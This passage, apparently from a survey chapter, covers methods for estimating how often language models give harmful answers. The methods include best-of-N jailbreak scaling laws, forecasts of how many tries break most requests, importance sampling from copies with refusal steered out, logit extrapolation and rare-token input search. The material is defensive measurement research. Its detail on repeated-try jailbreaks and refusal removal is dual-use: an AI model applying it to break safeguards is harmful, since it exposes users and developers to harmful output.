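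If the spread of p determines the curve, a tester can estimate the spread from a small experiment and calculate the rest of the curve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called SABER in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They make 100 tries at each request, count the successes and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. The calculation allows for chance, so a request with no successes in 100 tries may still have a small positive p.

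Their preferred version starts from the success rate measured at n tries and uses only α to extend it to N:

Forecast = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α

If 80% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.4, or about 92%. A smaller α would give a lower forecast. One passage in the paper mistakenly associates a small α with rapid growth, but the paper's formulas are right.

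Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, the same number Hughes and colleagues used. They tested twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. SABER's forecasts for 1,000 tries were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the twelve individual results average to 1.66.

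The baseline is easy to beat. It takes each request's observed success frequency as its true p, so a request with no successes in 100 tries gets a p of zero and is predicted never to break. A request with even one success gets a p of at least 1%, which makes it almost certain to break within 1,000 tries. The baseline's forecast for 1,000 tries is therefore nearly the same as the share of requests already broken within 100. SABER's preferred version also did better than a harder comparison, the curve of Hughes and colleagues fitted directly to the small test.

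The average error also looks small partly because six of the twelve true success rates were above 97%, where no sensible forecast can be far off in percentage points. The errors are larger relative to the share of requests that stayed unbroken. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, SABER predicted a success rate of 96.4% and the true rate was 98.7%. That is a difference of only 2.3 points, but the predicted unbroken share was 3.6% and the true share was 1.3%. The largest error in percentage points was for GPT-4.1 mini, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

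Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Forecasts from Hughes and colleagues' curve also tended to be too low when success was high. Both methods assume an exponent that settles at a fixed value, so their forecasts would be too low if the true exponent kept rising.

SABER can also estimate how many tries an attacker needs. Feng and colleagues used 200 tries per request to predict how many it would take for the attack to succeed on 95% of requests in three of the combinations. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 tries, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The method still worked with fewer requests, although the average error of its forecasts rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points when they used 40 of the 159 requests.

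A single Beta distribution does not fit every attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of another best-of-N attack, describes requests that broke on nearly every try alongside many that never broke in 100, and its model needed a separate group with a p of exactly zero. That group greatly changes forecasts for large numbers of attempts, because the success rate then levels off below 100%. But 100 tries are too few to show that such a group exists, since a request with a p of 1 in 1,000 would remain unbroken after 100 tries 90% of the time.

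### How more tries can reverse a ranking

Success rates grow at different speeds with repeated attempts, so the attack that works best with one try may not work best with a hundred. Suppose attack A always succeeds on 10% of requests and never on the others, while each try of attack B has an independent 1% chance of succeeding on any request. With one try, A's success rate is 10% and B's is 1%. B overtakes A at the eleventh try, and by 100 tries its success rate is 63%, while A's is still 10%.

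In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1 mini, the random variations that Hughes and colleagues had used at first succeeded on fewer requests than ADV-LLM, an attack in which a trained model writes text to add to the request. By 15 tries the random variations had overtaken ADV-LLM, and at 1,000 tries they succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM, according to the same judge.

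The number of tries can also change which model looks safer, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in Angell and colleagues' tests. The better model or defence depends on whether the danger comes from many people who try once or from a few who try thousands of times.

A comparison is also unfair if the attacks get different numbers of tries. In Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, one attack used a fixed template and got one answer per request, while another repeatedly rewrote the request and could get up to 25. On the model Vicuna-7B, the rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points. When the researchers limited each attack to five answers, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They also cut it from five separate searches to one in that experiment, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

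### Is it really a power law?

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the exponent never converges to a fixed value. He uses a model from the physics of glass, in which a particle sits in a trap until a random jolt carries it over a barrier. A jailbreak corresponds to the escape. Each request has a fixed barrier, and each varied version of it adds a random amount that matters less at higher temperatures. The chance of a harmful answer falls exponentially as the total barrier rises.

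Five numbers describe the barriers for a given language model and type of variation: the average and spread of the fixed part, the average and spread of the setting that controls the random part, and the correlation between the two. With one answer per version, only each request's combined barrier matters. In Biroli's model, that barrier follows a bell curve across requests, at least approximately. The logarithm of p then does too, which means p has a log-normal distribution.

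As the per-attempt success probability p approaches zero, a log-normal density falls faster than any power of p. A log-normal distribution therefore contains fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution that matches it elsewhere. As the number of attempts N grows, the share of requests not yet jailbroken falls roughly like a power law whose exponent increases with the logarithm of N.

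Biroli tested this on 400 AdvBench requests with two Qwen2.5 models, which have 3 and 7 billion parameters. In most of his experiments, he varied a request by randomly changing the model's internal representation of it, which requires access to the model itself. Changing the letters of the request instead gave different values for the five numbers, but the same kind of statistical model fitted the results.

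He measured the exponent at several points along the curve for the 7-billion-parameter model, using two judges, Granite Guardian and the stricter HarmBench classifier. With an exponent of 0.33, 47% of the requests that had not yet drawn a harmful response would still not have drawn one after ten times as many tries, compared with 13% for an exponent of 0.89.

| Tries per request | Exponent, Granite Guardian | Exponent, HarmBench classifier |
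|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

Some increase in the exponent is expected, because the Beta curve and the formula of Hughes and colleagues also get steeper before they approach their final exponent. But the measured exponent shows no sign of levelling off, which counts against both. When Biroli fitted Hughes and colleagues' formula to the first 100 tries, the fitted exponent stayed between 0.13 and 0.28 over the same range.

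Biroli's model also gave better forecasts than a Beta distribution or a power law. He fitted it to results from 100 versions of each request and predicted the share of requests that would remain unbroken after up to 10,000 versions. For the 7-billion-parameter model with the Granite judge, its forecast was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 2 for each of the other two. It was also more accurate than both with the HarmBench classifier.

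This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it does not show that his method saves work. He sampled 300 answers to each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 answers per request. The run he predicted used 10,000 versions with one answer each, so the fit took three times as many answers as the run. In contrast, SABER's test used 100 answers per request to predict the result of 1,000.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different ranges and measure error differently. Feng and colleagues went from 100 tries to 1,000 and measured errors in percentage points of success. Biroli went to 10,000 and measured errors as ratios of the unbroken share. If 2% of requests remain unbroken and the forecast was 4%, the forecast is wrong by a factor of two, but its success rate is off by only two percentage points (96% instead of 98%). A fixed exponent may therefore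 be good enough to forecast the success rate over a tenfold increase in tries, but too inaccurate to estimate how many tries would break the last few requests.

The choice of formula is also hard to test when many requests are never jailbroken. Biroli repeated the experiment with 200 HarmBench requests and nearly 2,000 tries at each. With the Granite judge, his model clearly beat the other methods. With the HarmBench classifier, 86 requests were never jailbroken, and all the methods gave close to the right answer.

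### Why the curve may turn exponential

A second disagreement concerns the far end of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that a power law can give way to much faster growth when an attacker adds text designed to weaken the model's refusals. They describe the unbroken share at large N as

C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

C, ν and μ are constants. Without the added text, μ is close to zero and the formula reduces to a power law. Under a strong attack, μ is positive and the exponential term eventually dominates. In the experiments, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B departed from a power law under attack, while the curve for a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law.

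They explain that under a strong attack, no request has a per-attempt success probability p arbitrarily close to zero. If the most resistant request has a p of 1 in 1,000, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, to 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.01% after 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues' theory also covers this case, where p has a positive minimum across requests.

Biroli thinks the change may instead come from the benchmark's limited number of requests. Once every request but the hardest has almost certainly been broken, the average depends on that request alone, and its chance of surviving falls exponentially with more attempts. A curve measured on 400 requests must therefore end in an exponential, even if the curve for the wider population of requests never would.

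He checked this by drawing random subsets of his requests. The curves for larger subsets turned exponential later, as his explanation predicts. If the cause were a true minimum shared by all requests, adding requests would not keep delaying that change.

This result depends on the judge. For the 3-billion-parameter model with Granite's labels, the turn came at around 100 tries. Biroli read a sample of answers without knowing the labels and found that only 14% of those Granite had flagged were actually harmful. On the 20 hardest requests, he found that only 2 of 97 answers flagged by Granite but not by the HarmBench classifier were harmful. The most resistant requests seemed to succeed largely because the judge made mistakes. With the HarmBench classifier, his model predicts the turn at around 20,000 tries, beyond the end of his run.

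Biroli's subsets show that a short benchmark can produce an exponential ending, but not that it produced the one Halder and colleagues saw. Halder and colleagues used text optimised against the language model, and Biroli says his own model does not cover such attacks. Repeating their experiment with a much longer list of requests would help to show whether the benchmark's length was the cause.

### From an attacker's curve to a deployment rate

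All of these curves show how many harmful requests succeed if someone keeps trying. A deployment rate covers the model's answers to all users, most of whom neither send such requests nor try thousands of versions of them.

The curve is closer to a rate at its start. At N = 1, each request gets one try, so the success rate is the average p over the requests on the list. This would match the share of real attackers' first tries that get harmful answers if the attackers sent the same mix of requests with the same kind of variation. Extending the estimate to later tries also requires knowing how many attackers there are, how often each one tries and when they stop.

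Suppose a service gives 3 billion answers a day, and 1,000 of its users each want an answer to one harmful request. The chance of success per attempt varies across these requests according to the Beta(1, 99) distribution. Each of these users stops at the first success, and nobody else gets a harmful answer.

| Maximum tries per attacker | Harmful answers per day | Deployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 300 million |
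| 100 | About 500 | 1 in 6 million |
| 1,000 | About 910 | 1 in 3.3 million |

The deployment rate varies by a factor of about 90 across the rows, even though the model is the same in each. The rate also depends on whether attackers keep trying after a success. If all 1,000 attackers made 100 tries each, even after succeeding, they would get about 1,000 harmful answers in total, but only about 500 attackers would get any.

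The average number of tries is not enough to calculate the rate. Suppose that 900 of the attackers try once and the other 100 would try up to 991 times. The average limit is still 100 tries, but only about 100 attackers succeed instead of 500. The 900 get nine harmful answers between them, and most of the extra tries by the other 100 go to requests that would have succeeded much sooner or that never succeed.

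A company could estimate these quantities from its records, though some requests would have more tries than others. Feng and colleagues simulated such uneven data, with an average of 50 tries per request, and forecast the success rate at 200 tries. SABER's errors were larger than when every request had the same number of tries, but its forecasts for GPT-4.1 mini were still at least 7 percentage points closer to the true rate than the baseline's.

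The company would also need to know which requests attackers send. A benchmark counts each of its requests once, while real attackers may concentrate on a few. Repeating a fixed list of requests also doesn't measure the success rate for requests that aren't on it. Anthropic addresses this problem by forecasting from the worst queries in a small test. A company can also limit the number of tries. If it suspends accounts after 20 refused requests, an attacker with one account reaches only the early part of the curve, and the success rate at 10,000 tries matters only for attackers who can open hundreds of accounts.

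## Sampling from a deliberately less safe copy of the model

Plain sampling is slow when failures are rare, but a developer can get failures much faster from a copy of the model with weaker safeguards. The copy fails more often than the original, so its failure rate has to be corrected. Importance sampling does this by calculating how much more likely the copy (the proposal) is than the original model (the target) to produce each answer. The result is an estimate of the probability that the original model gives a harmful answer to a given query.

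### Reweighting answers from the copy

Let p(x) be the probability that the target gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge labels x harmful and 0 otherwise. The harm probability P is the sum of p(x) × h(x) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P = Σ p(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

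The sum on the right is an average over answers drawn from the proposal, where each harmful answer counts as its weight, p(x)/q(x), and each harmless one as zero. To estimate this average, a tester draws n answers from the proposal, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by n. If the proposal gives a harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the target does, that answer counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The tester can calculate each weight exactly, because p(x) and q(x) are both products of token probabilities.

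This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated tests would equal P, as long as the proposal has some chance of giving every harmful answer that the target can give. This requirement, called the support condition, usually holds because language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability. It can fail if the software discards unlikely tokens before each draw.

Suppose the harm probability is 0.0001 for the target and 0.2 for the proposal, and every harmful answer has the same weight, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 draws, about 100 answers will be harmful, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. The only uncertainty is in the number of harmful answers, and the relative error is √(0.8/100), or about 9%. To be as precise, plain sampling would need about 125 harmful answers, which would take about 1.25 million draws. The proposal cuts the number of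 draws by a factor of 2,500.

The ideal proposal would give only harmful answers, in the same relative proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal P, so a single draw would give the exact probability. Nobody can construct this proposal directly, because its formula, p(x) × h(x)/P, contains P, which the test is meant to find.

### Why the savings shrink

The example assumes that the copy makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, which real copies don't do. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. Their formula is equivalent to

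(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + V/r]

Here r is the probability that the proposal gives a harmful answer. V is the variance of the weights of its harmful answers divided by the square of their average, which measures how uneven those weights are. The first part shrinks as the proposal gives harmful answers more often. The second part grows if the proposal boosts some harmful answers much more than others.

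Weights tend to be uneven because each one is a product of ratios, one for every token in the answer. Suppose these ratios vary independently by about 10% (more exactly, their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.1). With the other numbers from the example unchanged, the table shows how many draws would give a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling would take 1 million draws.

| Tokens on which the two models differ | Draws from the proposal |
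|---|---|
| None (constant weights) | 400 |
| 50 | 720 |
| 200 | 3,600 |
| 500 | 74,000 |
| 1,000 | 11 million |

In the last row, a fifth of the proposal's answers are still harmful, yet the test takes eleven times as many draws as plain sampling.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows more generally that the number of draws needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For rare failures, D is the average of ln[p(x)/(P × q(x))] over the target's harmful answers. With constant weights and r = 0.2, D is ln 5 and the rule gives five draws, just enough to expect one failure. If D is 10, the rule gives about 22,000 draws, and if D is 20, about 485 million.

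Too few draws usually make the estimate too low. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the theorem for rare events. According to one half of it, with far fewer than e^D draws, the estimate will probably fall well below the true value, provided the logarithms of the weights stay close to their average. The estimate is still unbiased, because a few enormous overestimates can balance many underestimates, but a developer who runs the test once will probably get an underestimate.

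Angell and colleagues express the support condition as a finite divergence between the target and the proposal. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes a case where this divergence is finite but the mean squared error is infinite. If answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so the error must be finite when the support condition holds, though it can still be too large for any practical test.

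### Making the copy

Angell and colleagues make their less safe copies by steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs and needs no retraining. They take the difference between the target's average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. This gives a direction associated with refusal, and weakening the activity along that direction makes the model refuse less often.

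Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but more of them are ones the target would almost never write, so the weights become more uneven. Angell and colleagues use two methods to keep the copy close to the target. Mixing sets each token's probability to a weighted average of the steered copy's and the target's. In switching, the copy writes the first part of the answer and the target writes the rest.

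After the switch, each token has the same probability under both models, so the later tokens don't affect the weight. In the table's example, switching after 50 tokens would keep the number of draws at about 720 however long the answer was, provided the harm rate stayed at 0.2. A steady harm rate is plausible only if answers that begin by complying tend to continue complying.

The steering strength, the share of the target in the mixture and the switching point all affect the error. Angell and colleagues choose them with the cross-entropy method, which searches for the available proposal with the smallest divergence from the ideal one. They start by drawing answers from copies with randomly chosen settings and having the judge label them. They then score each candidate combination of settings as follows:

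Score = Σ w(x) × h(x) × ln q(x)

The sum covers the stored answers, q(x) is the probability of an answer under the candidate settings, and w(x) is the answer's weight relative to the random mixture that produced it. The best candidate has the highest score. The weights make an answer that the target might give count for more than one that only a heavily steered copy would write. Every candidate is scored on the same stored answers, so the search needs no new samples.

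The score depends on the logarithm of q(x), so a few huge weights affect it less than they affect the error of the final estimate. It also depends on which failures the trial run found, so a type of failure that never came up has no influence on the choice of settings. Angell and colleagues chose the settings using a tenth of the StrongREJECT requests and applied them to all 313, although the best settings may differ between requests.

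### How accurate were the estimates?

For each of the five models in their repeated-sampling experiment, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per request from the chosen proposal and compared the estimates with those from 10,000 plain samples. Most estimates agreed closely. Overall, importance sampling matched the plain estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and Angell and colleagues say 500 draws are enough to estimate a probability of around 0.0001.

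This saving is much smaller than the 2,500-fold saving in the example with constant weights. If r were 0.2, a 20-fold saving at that probability would imply weights with a standard deviation about ten times their average. The saving is also only in the number of samples, and mixing can roughly double the computation per sample because it requires running both the copy and the target for each token.

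They also tested requests that don't ask for anything harmful but can still lead to a bad answer. Some tested for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, by stating an opinion and inviting the model to agree. Others tested for hallucination, or making up facts. One asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. They used 20 requests for each trait and tested two target models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination in these tests.

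Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the plain estimates are a poor standard at the lowest rates. At a rate of 0.0001, 10,000 plain draws produce about one failure, so the relative error is about 100%. If 500 draws from the proposal are as informative as 10,000 plain ones, they give the same relative error. It is therefore fair to describe an estimate as "on the order of" 0.0001, but 500 draws don't measure such a rate precisely.

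The comparison excludes requests with no failures in the 10,000 plain samples. Judging by the repeated-sampling experiment, this leaves about 56 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B and 85 for Phi-4. An efficient method would be most useful for the excluded requests. Leaving them out also distorts the references that remain. A request with a harm probability of 1 in 100,000 will usually be excluded, and if it is included, its reference is at least ten times too high.

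Some of the estimates are too low to check by plain sampling. For one StrongREJECT request, Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer 5 times in a trillion. The true probability may be that low, or the proposal's harmful answers may be ones that Phi-4 would hardly ever write, while Phi-4 gives other kinds of harmful answers more often.

### Tests by other researchers

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of this method on Llama-3.1-8B in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They allowed 1,024 samples per estimate and compared the average of five runs with a reference from 10,000 plain samples.

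| StrongREJECT category | Reference harm probability | Harmful share of proposal's answers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 1.79% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 2.13% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 0.57% |

The estimates are off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Plain sampling with 1,024 answers would have had standard errors of about 19%, 16% and 62% in a single run. But the proposal was hardly less safe than the target, and in two categories it was safer. This suggests that Liu and colleagues tuned the proposal badly, so we can't infer much from the results about how a better one would perform. Liu and colleagues were also promoting a competing method.

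Their other experiment is more informative because the proposal did fail often. They used a small model that writes children's stories and estimated how often it would continue a particular opening with a toxic story. The true rate was about 1.24 in 100,000. Their version of Angell and colleagues' method produced toxic stories in 45% of its draws. If the weights had been constant, 14,336 samples would have given a relative error of about 1%. In fact, the weights were so uneven that the standard deviation across 40 runs was three times the true rate, slightly worse than plain sampling would give with the same number of samples.

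Some settings allow a much larger reduction in the number of answers needed. Yang and colleagues create the copy they sample from by retraining the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested this on events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, for which sampling from the original model would take about 100 billion answers to reach a 10% relative error. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular token, so Yang and colleagues could calculate accurate reference values from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the token to appear.

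On GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model, the method cut computation by a factor of more than 800 on average for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. That figure includes the computation used to train the proposal. After training, 128 draws were usually enough to estimate a probability within a factor of about 15 of its true value. The reduction was much smaller when the event required three tokens in any order. Computation fell by a factor of 11 for the rarest such event, but for the more common ones, training the proposal took more computation than it saved. A harmful answer can take many more forms than a set of three words, so the larger reductions may not carry over to safety tests.

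### Extrapolating between two models

Another method from 2026, logit path extrapolation, also uses a less safe copy but doesn't calculate weights. It builds a series of models between the copy and the target, measures how often the less safe ones fail, and extends the trend to estimate how often the target fails.

A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before the software turns the scores into probabilities. At each token, the method combines the logits of the two models:

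Mixed logit = α × target's logit + (1 − α) × copy's logit

The mixed model is the copy at α = 0 and the target at α = 1. The procedure starts at α = 0.95 and moves towards the copy in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step, until the mixed model complies with the harmful request at least half the time. It then moves back towards the target, sampling up to 100 answers at each step, until the model complies in none of them. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and uses the line's value at α = 1 to estimate the target's compliance rate.

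If the mixed model complies 30% of the time at α = 0.5 and 3% at α = 0.7, the rate falls tenfold for each 0.2 increase in α. Extending that trend to α = 1 gives a rate of about 1 in 1,050. Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the measured rates. With 100 answers at α = 0.7, one more compliant answer would change the estimate to about 1 in 510, and one fewer to about 1 in 2,900. Fitting more than two points reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

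A simple case shows why the log probability of complying might be roughly linear in α. If the outcome depends on a single choice between a token that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply, the difference between their logits is the log odds of complying, which changes linearly with α. When compliance is rare, its odds and probability are almost equal, so the log probability is also nearly linear. Because a real answer involves many such choices, the method's developers call the pattern empirical and warn that it may not hold elsewhere. They saw it only at compliance rates well below 100%, and they leave rates above 50% out of the fit.

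One test of the method used Qwen 3 4B, a copy of it with the refusal direction removed, and 200 HarmBench requests. The requests that got no compliant answers in 100 tries were divided into two groups, depending on whether 100,000 tries produced at least one. The method distinguished the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers.

The 30-fold saving isn't comparable with Angell and colleagues' 10- to 20-fold saving because it comes from a ranking score, which depends only on whether requests that can succeed get higher estimates than those that never succeeded. The score would be the same if every estimate were a hundred times too low. The result is therefore good evidence that the method can find the requests most in need of further testing, but weaker evidence that it gives the right rates.

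The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance-sampling estimates used samples taken straight from the copy, without the mixing, switching or choice of settings that Angell and colleagues used to make the weights more even. The test therefore doesn't show which method is better when both are well tuned.

### When the copy fails in different ways

Both methods depend on the copy failing in the same ways as the target. One critic of logit path extrapolation gave an example where it doesn't. Suppose the copy often insults users with one word and almost never with another, while the target uses the first word in 1 of every million answers and the second in 10 of every million. Extrapolating from the copy finds only the first word and gives a rate of 1 in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

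The error would be in the same direction if each type of failure followed its own straight line. The total would fall steeply at first, while the copy's most common type of failure made up most of it, and then flatten out as the other type came to make up most of the total. A line fitted near the copy would therefore be too low at the target.

The critic suggested limiting how far the mixed model can depart from the target at each token. With a cap of 2, a token with a probability of 0.001 in the target could have at most 0.002 in the mixed model, so the failure the copy produces most often couldn't crowd out all the others. One of the method's developers replied that this was really a way to choose a proposal for importance sampling. The critic agreed that this was the original idea but thought it might also improve the extrapolation, if the trend being extrapolated remained a straight line.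 However, caps multiply over an answer, so a cap of 2 on each of 100 tokens allows the probability of an event to rise by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰. The critic therefore also proposed varying the cap by token and switching to the target once the total increase reached a limit.

Importance sampling is unbiased even if the copy almost never produces some of the target's types of failure, but unbiasedness is little help in a single test. Suppose the target's harm probability of 0.0001 comes from two types of failure, one of which the copy reproduces far more often than the other.

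| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the target | 0.00004 | 0.00006 |
| Probability in the proposal | 0.2 | 0.000001 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.0002 | 60 |

In 99.95% of tests with 500 draws, type B never appears. The estimate is then about 0.00004, less than half the true value. Its relative error seems to be only 9% because all the observed weights are equal. In the remaining 0.05% of tests, a single type B failure adds 60/500 to the estimate, bringing it to 0.12, which is 1,200 times too high. The average over all tests is correct, but almost no individual test gives an estimate near it.

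Yang and colleagues warn that evenly spread weights don't prove that a proposal covers all the important failures, because the answers with the largest weights are the least likely to appear. Another common check is whether the weights of all answers, harmful and harmless, average 1. Missing type B would lower that average by only 0.00006, far too little to notice.

Removing a model's tendency to refuse could plausibly cause this problem. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful answer about fake IDs opened with a legal warning. A copy that no longer refuses might skip such warnings, in which case it would rarely produce the harmful answers that open with a warning, which the target sometimes gives.

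Liu and colleagues measured the effect of missing failures by changing the definition of a toxic story after sampling. Their version of Angell and colleagues' method used a proposal built to find the most toxic stories, and its estimate for those was only 3% too high. When they reused the same samples with lower and lower thresholds, to count milder stories as well, the estimates were too low by 20%, 36% and 58%. This test is deliberately hard, since a developer could build a new proposal for each definition. But it shows that the method can underestimate the failure rate when the judge counts a wider range of failures than the proposal was built to find.

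Mixing in the target model offers partial protection. If a tenth of the answers come entirely from the target, no weight can exceed 10, so one surprising failure can't push the estimate to 12%. But the test would still probably miss type B, because only about 50 of the 500 draws would come from the target. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models at every token. If the target's share is a half, this limits the weight to 2 per token, or about a million after 20 tokens, which is too high to give much protection.

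A developer could also run the test with two copies made in different ways, such as one steered and one retrained. If the estimates differ by more than their apparent errors, at least one copy is missing some failures. Agreement would be reassuring, although both copies could miss the same failures. If harmful output is common enough, the developer can sample the target directly and check whether its failures resemble the copy's. This is impossible at the very low rates where importance sampling is most attractive.

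Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling only from the target. Their method starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals to sort the unfinished answers into groups. It then copies answers in sparse groups, which are often closer to failure, and drops some from crowded ones. Each answer carries a share of its group's probability, so the final estimate is unbiased. When the researchers widened the definition of a toxic story, the estimates from most versions of this method stayed within about 6% of the reference. However, the method saves fewer samples than using a less safe copy does. In the experiment with an event rate of 1.24 in 100,000, one of the best versions needed about half as many samples as plain sampling.

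### Why outsiders can't use these methods

Importance sampling needs the exact probability that the target would assign to each answer the copy writes. A chatbot's website shows only the target's own answers, without their probabilities. Outsiders could still produce harmful answers with an open-weight model, but they couldn't calculate the importance weights. Steering also requires access to the target's internal activity. Angell and colleagues list this need for access as a limitation of their method and suggest that future versions might need only the model's output logits and the ability to supply the beginning of an answer.

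Logit path extrapolation has a similar requirement, because it combines the logits of both models at every token. A company can easily meet this requirement if it has kept versions of its model from before safety training, but an outside researcher would need the company to provide access or run the test.

Liu and colleagues say their method can work without access to a model's internals if a classifier scores the unfinished answers instead. The tester would still need a service that can continue an answer from where it paused. This version's estimates for the three categories on Llama-3.1-8B were off by 32%, 46% and 61%, so it had no clear advantage over plain sampling with the same number of answers.

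## Estimating how often inputs trigger a rare single-token output

Angell and colleagues hold the query fixed and study how the model's answers vary. Other researchers instead give the model random inputs, have it produce a single token by greedy decoding, and estimate how often that token is a particular rare one.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, started this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. For a target token t, they want to know

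P(t) = the probability that M(x) = t for a random input x from D

D is a distribution of inputs with an exact mathematical definition, and M(x) is the token with the highest logit after input x.

Greedy decoding is suitable here because the event of interest is itself a greedy output, although it is a poor way to estimate how often sampled answers are harmful. Each input either triggers the token or doesn't, and one run of the model shows which. P(t) is the average of these outcomes, scored as one or zero, like the deployment rate of a chatbot that always decodes greedily and answers in one token.

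P(t) can be far below the rate at which a sampling chatbot produces t, because it counts only the inputs after which t is the most likely token. Suppose a model gives t a probability of 1 in a million after every input. Greedy decoding never picks t, so P(t) is zero, but a chatbot that samples at temperature 1 would produce it about once per million inputs.

### Inputs, models and true rates

Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions. In each one, all inputs have the same length and the token at each position is independent of the others. One distribution produces strings of hexadecimal digits. Another produces strings that start with "He screamed:" and continue with fragments of words in capital letters. The one called "english" produces strings of unrelated words, such as "invent School not found from cm an in one".

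The experiments used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. Plain sampling, with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution, provided the true rates. The 256 target tokens per distribution were chosen at random from those with measured rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

Each estimation method had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. With that many plain samples, the chance of seeing a given token at least once is 48% for a token at the top of the range and about 1 in 15,000 for one at the bottom.

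### Searching for inputs that trigger the token

Two of the four methods use importance sampling on inputs instead of answers. They draw inputs from a distribution q that favours inputs likely to produce the target token, then weight each input that triggers the token by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original input distribution.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probabilities at each position separately. It runs the model on some inputs and computes the gradient of the target's logit, which approximates how much the logit would change if a different token stood at a given position. Averaging these gradients over many inputs gives every possible token a score sᵢ at position i. The new probabilities are

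qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) × exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and T controls how strongly the scores count. With T = 1, the probability of a token with a score of 3, relative to one with a score of 0, increases about 20-fold. This formula gives the highest average score for a given Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original distribution. The scores are averages over inputs from q, and q depends on the scores, so the method has to compute both together.

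Because ITGIS adds up separate contributions, it can miss combinations. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same, no token is good or bad by itself. Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) deals with this by scoring the whole input with the target's actual logit, Mₜ(x):

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(Mₜ(x)/T)

Sampling directly from this distribution is infeasible because converting the right-hand side into probabilities would require summing over every possible input. MHIS uses a random walk instead. At each step, it picks a position at random and uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, an idea borrowed from the jailbreak attack GCG. It then accepts the change with a probability that depends on the ratio of q for the new and old inputs, in which the unknown sum cancels, and on how likely the walk was to propose this change compared with the reverse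 one. After enough steps, the walk visits each input with about the frequency given by q.

Both methods need to find at least one input that triggers the token. If they find none, the estimate is zero.

### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods don't need a triggering input. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, record some of its internal values, fit a distribution to those values, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target.

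Gaussian Logit Difference is the simpler method, which Wu and Hilton included as a baseline. For each input, it subtracts the highest logit from the target token's logit. The model outputs the target when the difference is zero. The method fits a normal distribution to the differences and calculates the probability of a value of zero or more. If the average is −12 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is six standard deviations away and the estimate is about 1 in a billion. The estimate is very sensitive to the fit. A standard deviation of 2.1 would make it more than five times as high.

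Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the model's last activation vector, a list of numbers (512 in these models) from which the final step computes all the logits. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the vector for each.
2. Whiten the vectors, which means transforming them so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target, and take its direction.
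4. Split each vector into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
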